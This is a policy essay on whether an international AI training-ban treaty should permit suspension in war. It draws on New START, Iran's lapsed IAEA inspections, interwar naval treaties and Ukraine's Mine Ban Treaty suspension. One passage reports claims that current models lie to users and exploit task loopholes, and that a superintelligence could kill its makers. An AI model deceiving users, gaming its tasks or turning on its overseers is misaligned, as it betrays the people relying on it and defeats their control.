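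President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. The Russian foreign ministry said the same day that the country was not withdrawing and would keep to the numerical limits for now (The Washington Times, 2023). Russia gave formal notice on 28 February. Putin said Russia would resume participation only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

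New START had no derogation clause, so this was not a derogation. But it left the central limits in force and suspended the checks, which is close to what a derogation clause in an AI treaty would do. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes what stopped that year, and the department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) covers 2024.

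| Check | What it showed | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | The number of warheads on a missile that the inspectors chose | Refused an American inspection in August 2022 and allowed none afterwards | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data | Total warheads, missiles and bombers, and warheads at each base | Missed the update due in March 2023 and later ones | Withheld its own updates from March 2023 |
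| Notifications | Changes in the status or location of missiles and launchers | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry | Flight data from missile tests | Refused to discuss which launches to share | Stopped sharing |
| Joint commission | A place to raise doubts about compliance | Refused to meet | Proposed an emergency meeting in March 2023 |

These checks reinforced one another. When American inspectors arrived at a missile base, the Russians had to state how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this for up to ten intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles a year, a small sample, but Russia could not know which missile they would choose. The inspectors could also check their count against the totals in the twice-yearly data, and use the notifications to see what had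 changed since.

In March 2023 the United States told Russia that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by the whole treaty. It then withheld its own data and notifications as countermeasures, steps that would normally breach a duty but that international law permits to bring another state back into compliance. The United States described these steps as proportionate and reversible, and it kept to the numerical limits. In May 2023 it published its own totals for warheads and launchers, a small part of the data it was withholding from Russia.

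The American response shows how arms control differs from human rights treaties. When Turkey derogated from the right to liberty, its neighbours had no reason to lock up their own citizens without a hearing. In arms control, a state that no longer checks its rival has less reason to let the rival check it, so one side's suspension tends to lead to the other's. Some reporting continued because other agreements required it. The United States still notified Russia of missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major exercises under a 1989 agreement. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly put their most important warnings in a separate agreement.

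### What the United States could still tell

The United States had begun to lose information about Russia's arsenal before the suspension. Both sides stopped inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia never let them restart. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's last data, from September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The State Department then told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had complied throughout 2022, although it thought Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year.

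In its next assessments, the US State Department saw no sign of large violations but grew less sure about small ones. As of 1 July 2023, it saw no significant activity above the limits, but it warned that its confidence "will diminish over time", according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. For 2024, the department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it believed that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. It called this a serious compliance concern.

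The doubt arose partly because Russia was so close to the limit. Warheads count as deployed when they sit on deployed missiles. If a submarine reloaded its missiles after a long refit, the total could exceed 1,550 until Russia removed warheads somewhere else. Before the suspension, Russia would have notified Washington that the missiles had changed status. Without that notification, intelligence analysts had to work out that the status had changed and then guess how many warheads each missile carried.

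They did this without any inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States based its suspicion of a small breach on national technical means, the arms control term for a state's own satellites and other intelligence systems. These systems could suggest a breach but not confirm it. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to keep to the limits, but it declined to discuss the American concern or provide information about it.

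The State Department acknowledged that the lost inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number of warheads, but said they would have been "uniquely valuable" in judging compliance. It also concluded that the violations did not threaten American national security. Ten extra warheads would have been less than one per cent of Russia's permitted total, and neither side's ability to retaliate depended on them.

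The central limits therefore seem to have held, at least roughly, for the three years after the checks stopped. Supporters of a derogation clause can fairly cite this, but there are reasons to doubt that the promise itself kept the two countries within the limits. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both had planned their new weapons on the assumption that they would stay within them. Analysts told The Washington Times that Russia, with its army under strain in Ukraine, was in no position for an arms race. Russia gave up little by keeping its promise, whereas a government that expected a larger AI model to win a war would have a strong reason to break a training ban.

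### After the limits expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, records that his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them.

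This informal restraint is harder to rely on than the suspended treaty was. Each side decides for itself whether the other has exceeded the old limits, with no agreed data and no commission where they can raise disputes. On 6 February a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, said the United States had warheads in reserve that it could deploy if the president ordered it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that the loss of information and dialogue encourages both governments to plan for the worst case.

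The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load weapons stored at its bomber bases onto aircraft within days or weeks, but that adding warheads to its submarines would take many months because each boat has to return to port. It estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and perhaps 200 to 300 to its submarines, and that in the extreme case both arsenals could nearly double. A large increase would require a great deal of work at bases that satellites watch, so it would probably become visible before either side finished.

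Talks on a replacement have barely started. On 28 September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. When Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This statement of intent restores none of the lost checks.

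### Iran's missing uranium

Inspections in Iran ended much more abruptly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran has promised not to make nuclear weapons. A separate safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, requires Iran to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declarations. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day war, in which nuclear sites were struck. In early July, Iran enacted a law suspending its cooperation with the agency. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and further damaged nuclear facilities.

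Both of Iran's promises formally remained in force. The safeguards agreement lasts as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency treats it as binding. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that giving inspectors access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The month before, the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply with its safeguards duties, the first such referral in twenty years. The agency acknowledges that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation" but has not accepted that they release Iran from inspection.

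Iran blames the attackers for the loss of monitoring. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. This argument has some force, because inspectors cannot safely enter a site that may be bombed again, and a full declaration of where the surviving uranium is could help an attacker choose its next targets. A government at war might make much the same argument about its data centres.

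Iran's conditions for resuming inspections go further than safety requires. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November 2026 that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's other conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Nobody can say when a war has ended permanently, so the suspension has no usable end date. Under a human rights derogation clause, Iran would have to justify each closure and reopen each site once the danger there had passed.

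The most important gap concerns highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that this figure describes a single day and is not a current inventory. The agency's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or about 42 kilograms of material at 60 per cent. By that measure, the whole stock could supply roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

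The agency no longer knows where this uranium is, how much survives or what form it is in. In September 2026 its inspectors visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr but had no access to other facilities. Grossi told the board in November that, apart from information on Bushehr, Iran had sent no reports on the state of its declared material and facilities. The agency's report of 13 November stated that it could not conclude "that there has been no diversion" of declared material from peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran denies seeking a bomb, and the agency's inability to check does not prove that anyone has moved uranium to a weapons programme.

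On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, before they could inspect it. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that seventeen months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

In its November report, the IAEA proposed that inspectors return gradually, starting with technical steps. Six days later, at a board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran to readmit inspectors and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States had itself bombed some of the sites, so Iran's government can easily answer the criticism at home.

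### What intelligence can replace

In both cases, outside observers could still see large structures but not what was inside them. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. An expert at the Federation of American Scientists has proposed an agreement that would rely on such observation instead of inspectors. In Iran, satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where the country stores its 60 per cent enriched uranium, but inspectors can't tell what the vehicles carried. Grossi could say in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding its damaged nuclear sites, but he could not give a similar assurance about the uranium.

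Knowledge of Russia's arsenal lasted much longer than knowledge of Iran's uranium. The American assessment of Russia took years to slip from probable compliance to a possible small breach. The United States had more than a decade of inspections and data to build on, and a big change in the arsenal would need months of visible work. The agency lost track of Iran's uranium almost at once, because containers of uranium can leave a site by road and the bombing had scattered or buried the evidence.

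A mistake about Iran would also matter more. Miscounting Russia's warheads by ten would hardly have changed the nuclear balance, but if the agency is wrong about a tenth of Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium, Iran may have enough for a bomb. A limit can survive a period of uncertain verification when small violations are harmless and large ones take a long time. AI training runs could be both quick and dangerous, and a satellite image of a data centre would show the building and its cooling equipment but not what the chips were computing.

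### Why an unchecked promise is weaker evidence

When inspectors can look and find nothing, their silence is evidence that a state is complying. Their silence means much less when they cannot look. An invented example shows how much. Suppose that other governments think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating, and that inspections would expose a cheat in eight years out of ten. After a year without a discovery, the chance that the state is cheating falls to about 2 per cent:

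0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

Now suppose that inspections stop and the remaining intelligence would expose a cheat in only one year out of ten. After another quiet year starting from the same 10 per cent, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent:

0.10 × 0.90 ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 0.09

The state has the same clean record in both cases, but in the second, without inspections, its rivals have learned almost nothing from it. The starting chance that the state is cheating may also be higher, since a government that expects to escape detection has more reason to cheat. The State Department similarly noted that the risk of exposure during a New START inspection could deter Russia from declaring false numbers. If the starting chance rose to 30 per cent, a year with no inspections and no detected cheating would lower it only to about 28 per cent, and a rival facing that risk might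 well decide to break the limit first.

Resuming the checks would not always reveal what had happened while they were suspended. American inspectors who returned to Russian bases could count warheads again, and within a few visits they would know much more about the current arsenal. Inspectors returning to Iran would have a harder task. If they found 380 kilograms of uranium and 60 were missing, they would have to establish whether the missing uranium lay under rubble or had been moved to a secret site. After a gap in chip monitoring, inspectors might find every declared chip in its place and still be unable to tell whether someone had trained a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere.

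## Have arms control treaties allowed suspension in war?

New START had no clause for wartime suspension, but some older arms control texts did. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, stated in 2011 that war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty. A government that wants its duties to lapse in war therefore generally needs a clause that permits it. The main naval powers agreed on such clauses in 1922 and 1936. Between those dates, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, drafted one for a general disarmament treaty under the heading "Derogations", twenty years before the ECHR.

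| | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | League of Nations draft, 1930 | London Naval Treaty, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A war that affects the party's naval defence | A change of circumstances that menaces national security, with or without war | A war that materially affects the party's naval needs |
| Who judges | The party itself | The party itself | The party itself |
| Notice | Before suspending; must state that the emergency requires it | Immediately, with the extent and a full explanation | Promptly, naming the duties suspended |
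| What stays in force | Articles XIII and XVII | Provisions "expressly designed to apply in the event of war" | Nothing |
| What other parties may do | Consult, then suspend too if they cannot agree | Give their views on the situation | Consult, then suspend too if they cannot agree |
| End | When hostilities end, followed by a conference | When the reasons have ceased | On a date the parties settle after the war |

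### Battleships in 1922

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a battleship-building race. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, a class that included battleships. The United States and Britain could eventually have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The parties had to tell each other the size and building dates of every replacement ship, but no inspectors checked the figures.

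Under Article XXII, a power at war could suspend nearly all of these duties "for the period of hostilities" if it believed that the war affected its naval defence. It could suspend the ceilings, the size limits and the reports on the same day. It had to notify the other powers that the emergency required suspension, but it did not have to list the duties it was suspending or offer any evidence, and nobody could overrule it.

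Only two duties had to continue. Article XIII barred the parties from turning a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, with a limited exception for aircraft carriers. Article XVII barred a power at war from seizing a warship that its yards were building for another country and using it in its own fleet. Britain had done this in 1914 with two battleships intended for the Ottoman Empire.

The treaty contains no reasons for these exceptions, but readers can infer one for each from its wording. Article XVII applied only when a power was at war, so allowing its suspension in war would have left it with no effect. It also protected the foreign buyer, which might not be involved in the war.

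Article XIII probably survived because ships were scrapped in stages. For the first group of ships, the owner had six months to remove the guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment, and eighteen months to sink the hull, break it up or convert it into a target. For perhaps a year, a government could therefore own a disarmed battleship that it might still refit, while its rivals were destroying their own ships in return and could not get them back. The duty also became easier to keep with time, because a ship could not be refitted once it was broken up.

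The rest of Article XXII shows that the drafters expected one suspension to lead to others. After one power suspended its duties, the others had to consult about temporary changes to the treaty. If they could not agree, each of them could suspend its own duties for as long as the war lasted. If Italy had gone to war in the Mediterranean in 1930 and suspended the limits, and the consultation had failed, Japan could have started building battleships in the Pacific while at peace. The treaty formally permitted the kind of chain reaction that followed Russia's suspension of New START.

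The clause mattered because the parties had almost no other way out of the treaty. None of them could end it before 31 December 1936. Ending it required two years' notice and would end it for all five. A power at war in 1925 would have had to use Article XXII, persuade the others to amend the treaty, or break it.

### The League's "derogations" article

The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930) would have limited soldiers, aircraft, warships and military spending, but it left the figures blank for a later conference to fill in.

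Under its derogation clause, Article 50, a government could temporarily suspend any provision, even in peacetime, if a change of circumstances was, in its own opinion, a menace to its national security. A neighbour's rearmament might have been enough. While the drafters were at work in Geneva, the British MP Fenner Brockway asked the government about press reports that its delegate wanted a derogation for rebellion within the Empire. The Foreign Secretary referred him to an earlier answer, according to Hansard (1930), the record of British parliamentary debates.

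Governments could not suspend provisions "expressly designed to apply in the event of war". The draft did not list these provisions, but at least two seem to qualify. Article 20 repeated the 1922 rule against using warships built for other countries. In Article 39 the parties promised not to use poison gas, subject to reciprocity, and renounced bacteriological warfare "unreservedly". The draft would therefore have let a government double its army during a crisis while still banning it from using germ weapons.

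A party could also have suspended its regular reports, which were due every year on troops, spending and aircraft, and within a month of laying the keel of each new warship. Article 50 partly replaced these by requiring other reports. The government had to tell the other parties immediately what it was suspending and send "a full explanation" at the same time. When the reasons for the suspension ended, it had to bring its forces back down to the agreed level and report that too.

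The draft also came closer than the naval treaties to having a supervisor. It provided for a Permanent Disarmament Commission whose members would not represent their governments and would decide by majority. If a vote arose from a suspension, the members appointed by the countries concerned would not count towards the majority. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, each of the two leading powers can block a decision about itself. But the League's Commission could only report and advise, and had no power to end a suspension.

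No government invoked Article 50, because the draft never became a treaty. In March 1933 Britain gave the disarmament conference a new text, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), but the conference failed to adopt any convention.

### Any or all duties in 1936

The United States, France and the British Empire signed a second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. It dropped the ceilings on total tonnage and relied on limits for individual ships and on exchanges of information. Article 24 let a party at war suspend "any or all" of its duties, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The only improvement on the 1922 treaty's clause was that the party had to specify which duties it was suspending.

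The treaty's peacetime escape clauses were more carefully drafted. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty built or ordered a ship that broke the limits, the parties could exceed them too after giving notice, consulting and waiting three months. They did this in 1938, raising the battleship limit to 45,000 tons because they suspected Japan of building larger ships. Even then, they still had to send each other a ship's particulars, including its displacement, speed and guns, before laying its keel.

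Normally a party had to declare its building programme every year and could not start a ship until four months after the others had received the details. Under Article 26, if some other change of circumstances affected its security, it could depart from the declared programme after a three-month notice period and then skip the four-month wait. It still had to respect the limits on size and guns, and to send the details before construction began.

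Of these texts, this comes closest to keeping the main limit while relaxing the procedures around it. It is only a partial precedent for an AI treaty, because the article did not cover war and much reporting continued. The parties also declared in Article 29 that nothing in their treaty should "constitute a precedent for any future treaty".

The war clauses were rarely tested, and the treaty texts cannot show how well they worked. The 1922 treaty ended in December 1936, after Japan gave notice. Its parties had fought several wars by then, including Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, but no naval war with each other. The 1936 treaty was due to run until the end of 1942. When Britain and France went to war with Germany in September 1939, Article 24 allowed them to stop observing the treaty lawfully, and its limits never took effect again.

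### Civil aviation and chemical weapons

Two later treaties took opposite approaches. The Chicago Convention of 1944 sets common rules for international civil aviation. Under Article 89, it does not limit the "freedom of action" of states affected by a war, whether they are fighting or neutral. The same applies to a state that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport.

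Article 89 does not protect any core rules from suspension, require that suspension be necessary, or make a state name the rules it is setting aside. These safeguards were easy to leave out of a largely technical treaty. If a country under attack stops following the rules on landing rights or customs procedures, it harms airlines but does not expose its neighbours to a new weapon. Many governments will not need Article 89 to close their skies, because Article 9 allows temporary flight bans in an emergency. In human rights law terms, Article 9 is a limitation and Article 89 is a very broad derogation clause.

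The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has no clause allowing suspension in war. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, possess or use chemical weapons, and the duties to declare facilities and accept inspectors have no wartime exception either. A party may withdraw on 90 days' notice under the convention's supreme-interests clause, but the convention states that withdrawal does not affect a state's duties under other rules, particularly the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas in war. The drafters could rule out suspension partly because they allowed withdrawal, and they could allow withdrawal partly because the older ban would still apply.

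### Leaving or suspending?

For a government in danger, the major advantage of withdrawal over derogation is that it lifts the main ban, which no derogation clause with a non-derogable core can do. The government also decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at stake, and after withdrawing it no longer has to defend each measure to a treaty body.

Withdrawal also has some advantages for the other parties. They know whether the departing state is still bound by the treaty, and they can use the notice period to negotiate or prepare. The departing state loses its vote and its right to information about the others, so it is less likely to leave over a minor inconvenience. A government might suspend inspections far more readily if it could remain a party to the treaty.

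Derogation suits a short crisis better than withdrawal does. If war broke out on 1 March, a government that gave 90 days' notice of withdrawal would still have to admit inspectors until the end of May, by which time the war might be over. Under a derogation clause, it could close a threatened site to inspectors on the first day and remain bound by the rest of the treaty. Resuming its full duties would also be easier, because a state that has withdrawn must rejoin, which may require a vote in a parliament that has lost interest.

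Some drafters have tried to prevent states from leaving a treaty at all during war. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the clearest example, and Ukraine tested this restriction in 2025.

### Ukraine and the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or approaches them. It has no article on suspension. A party can normally leave six months after giving notice. But under Article 20, if the party is fighting an armed conflict when the six months end, "the withdrawal shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict".

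Ukraine is a party to the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, but Russia is not. Russian forces have used these mines extensively since the invasion, and Ukraine's government wanted to be able to use them too. On 15 July 2025 the Ukrainian parliament passed a law suspending the treaty, and the president signed it the same day, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*. The law passed with 299 votes, and the suspension was to last until Russia's aggression had fully ended, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Parliament Approves Suspension of Ottawa Treaty*.

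Ukraine's law suspending the Mine Ban Treaty relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Under that article, a state can leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukraine's notice to the other parties, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is a single sentence that invokes the Vienna Convention without naming an article or giving a reason. Ukraine's notices under human rights treaties, by contrast, identify the articles it is suspending.

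Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, examined the legal arguments in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He first considered whether a right to leave a treaty includes the lesser right to suspend it. He thinks it does, but only on the same conditions. Under those conditions, a suspension would take effect when the war ended and Ukraine no longer needed it.

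The general law of treaties offers several other grounds for suspension, but most are easy to rule out. Ukraine could not rely on consent, because the other parties had not given it, or on a breach by Russia, because Russia had never joined the treaty. It could not plead impossibility either, because it could still physically comply.

Ukraine's best argument is a change of circumstances. Ukraine would have to show that peace, or at least not facing an enemy free to use mines, was an essential basis of its consent to the treaty. It would also have to show that the parties did not foresee the change and that the change radically transformed its remaining duties. Kolb considers such a claim possible but very uncertain, and notes that no international court has accepted one since the Vienna Convention took effect. Even a good claim would not have suspended the treaty at once, because a state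 must first notify and consult the other parties.

The treaty's wording also counts against Ukraine. The parties promised "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, and they wrote a rule for members who want to leave during a war, so it is hard to argue that they did not foresee a member at war wanting to be free of the ban. Ukraine could reply that they did not foresee an invasion on this scale by a neighbour outside the treaty, but the withdrawal rule makes no exception for the victim of an attack.

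On 17 October 2025, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland sent the UN Secretary-General objections to Ukraine's announcement. Norway followed, as did Colombia in December. Ireland sent its objection directly to Ukraine. France, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom also responded in writing. Switzerland condemned Russia's invasion and use of mines, but maintained that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect.

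Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) urged the parties to decide formally at their annual meeting in Geneva whether the treaty can be suspended, and they did so in December. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". It called on Ukraine to keep engaging as a party and invited it to a cooperative dialogue, but imposed no penalty. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, welcomed the decision in *States Parties Affirm* as proof that governments cannot pause the treaty when it suits them.

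In practice, Ukraine has acquired, produced and used new antipersonnel mines, including types dropped by drones, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), published on 24 November with that year's *Landmine Monitor*. Neither source is neutral, since the *Monitor* is the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which Human Rights Watch helped to found. But their legal conclusion that Ukraine remains fully bound matches the parties' own decision of 2025.

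The withdrawal rule had the awkward effect of keeping Ukraine, which was under attack, in the treaty while letting neighbours of Russia that only feared attack leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were at peace when they gave notice between June and August 2025, and all five were free of the treaty by late February 2026. Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

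A ban on leaving during war can therefore encourage nervous governments to leave before a war starts. Kolb raises the related worry that states may avoid joining such treaties at all. The evidence is mixed. The five departures were the first in the treaty's history, but it still has 162 parties, and Lebanon joined during a conflict.

A derogation clause that preserved the ban would not have solved Ukraine's problem, because Ukraine wanted the banned weapon itself, not permission to skip a report or refuse a visit.

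### What drafters released and what they kept

The three interwar texts let states suspend both the main limits and the reporting duties in an emergency. The Chicago Convention also frees states from all its rules, while the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Mine Ban Treaty keep both their bans and their reporting duties in force.

The purpose of each limit probably explains much of this. The preamble to the 1922 treaty mentions reducing "the burdens of competition in armament", which is a peacetime aim. The other parties could hardly expect a power fighting for its survival to keep to its permitted number of battleships. New battleships also took years to build, so a suspension did not immediately change the balance at sea. Rules about gas, germs and mines exist largely because of what those weapons do in war, so a clause suspending the rules in war would defeat their purpose.

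The interwar drafters also had less reason to separate limits from checks. Telling a rival the tonnage of a new cruiser was far less intrusive than letting its officers into the shipyard, and neither naval treaty provided for such visits. Inspection became a large part of arms control only later, which made it possible for a government to accept a limit in wartime but refuse the inspectors. Russia took that position on New START, although the treaty had no clause allowing it. A treaty that allowed governments to suspend inspections but not limits would have little precedent in arms control beyond the peacetime adjustments of 1936.

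## Does a ban on dangerous training runs belong among the duties that cannot be suspended?

If an AI treaty let inspections lapse in war but kept its training ban in force, it would protect the ban in the way human rights treaties protect the ban on torture. The naval treaties never did that for their ceilings on battleships. Human rights practice and arms control suggest four tests for whether a duty deserves such protection:

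- Could a state at war ever need to break it?
- Can the treaty state the forbidden act precisely?
- Does the duty keep its point if an enemy breaks it?
- Would anyone notice a breach?

No court applies these tests as a set, and a duty need not pass them all. For example, interrogators often believe that torture works and usually do it in secret, yet all three human rights treaties forbid states from suspending the ban on it. The tests matter more for a ban on dangerous training runs because no state has yet accepted one, so it can't rely on the moral consensus that supports the ban on torture.

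### Could a larger model win a war?

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, argue that no government would gain from building a superintelligence, even in war. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read a model's goals from those numbers or put chosen goals into them by hand. Models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it. A system far more capable than people might kill its makers along with everyone else, either to stop them building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Scher and colleagues therefore call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and describe the incentive to cheat as illusory.

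Others think a more capable model could decide a war. Amodei (2025), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in the Wall Street Journal that AI would probably become "the most powerful and strategic technology in history". By 2027, he expected AI systems to outperform Nobel laureates in most fields of science and engineering and to complete tasks that take people months or years, such as designing new weapons. If he is right, a government that trained such a system early in a war might gain weapons its enemy could not match before the war ended. He also considered armies of fully autonomous drones in his June 2026 essay on AI policy, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

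Anthropic has made a similar case to the American government. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at the company, told a Senate committee that the most capable models would power military cyber operations as well as science and manufacturing, and that the United States and its allies should keep as large a lead as possible. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* (2026) argues that authoritarian governments would use the most advanced AI to gain a military advantage over democracies, and counts a lead by the Chinese Communist Party among the greatest threats.

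The American defence department's policy is to move quickly on AI. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, sent commanders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) in which he promised them the full benefit of the country's computing resources. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and those of its makers. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also promised a "wartime approach" to internal obstacles, including testing and evaluation.

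These statements are weaker evidence of the need for a forbidden training run than they seem. Hegseth mainly wants the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and under the MIRI draft an army could keep using every model it already had. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes his strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. The other advocates all speak for one company, which sells the kind of model a ban would stop.

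Anthropic's argument also depends on the assumption that new AI capabilities will spread almost immediately and soon change the military balance. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, disputes this. An army has to test a new weapon, manufacture it and train soldiers to use it. If that takes three years, a training run in the first month of a war would not help a government that expects to lose within a year. Cyber operations are an exception, because a model that finds weaknesses in enemy software could be useful within days.

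### How much risk would a losing government take?

Some people who expect a military advantage from AI also expect danger. Amodei has put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, he said that if the United States and China were equally matched, it would be rational for both to keep developing the technology for its economic and military value, "absent very strong evidence of danger". Whether a state could need a forbidden training run therefore depends on how likely the state is to lose control of the resulting system.

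Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a government has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, and a larger model would raise this to 80 per cent if the government kept control of it. Let *p* be the chance that it loses control and everyone dies. Count victory as 1, extinction as 0 and defeat as *d*, somewhere between them. The run looks worthwhile to this government if

(1 − *p*) × (0.8 + 0.2*d*) > 0.4 + 0.6*d*

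| What defeat would mean | Value of *d* | Highest risk of extinction the government would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a border province | 0.9 | 4% |
| Foreign occupation | 0.5 | 22% |
| To its leaders, as bad as extinction | 0 | 50% |

If a training run carried a 15 per cent risk of human extinction, a government that might lose a province would refuse it, but one that expected occupation would order it. The calculation also leaves out everyone else, including countries on other continents that would face the same risk and gain nothing from the victory. The best argument for protecting the ban from suspension is that the governments most willing to take the risk would otherwise decide for the rest of the world.

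Nobody knows the true value of *p*. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But these estimates are about AI in general, and a treaty has to forbid particular training runs.

The risk from any one training run at the MIRI threshold of 10^24 FLOP is probably very small. Dozens of models had been trained with more compute than that by mid-2025, and none of them threatened human survival. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because it is below the level at which they expect danger. A government might want a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on drone video or intercepted radio traffic, and would have little reason to fear that the model would destroy it. It could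 ask the treaty's technical body for an exception, but if it were fighting the United States or China, its enemy could veto the request.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict the size at which dangerous abilities will appear, so the limit must leave a wide margin. A wide margin is sensible in peacetime, when its costs are mostly commercial. In war, it would deny an army models that are useful and probably harmless, and the government could honestly argue for breaking the ban. The claim that no state could need a forbidden run is much more convincing above 10^27 FLOP, around or beyond the largest runs of 2026, because people have little or no experience of what such models can do.

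### How precisely can a treaty define the forbidden run?

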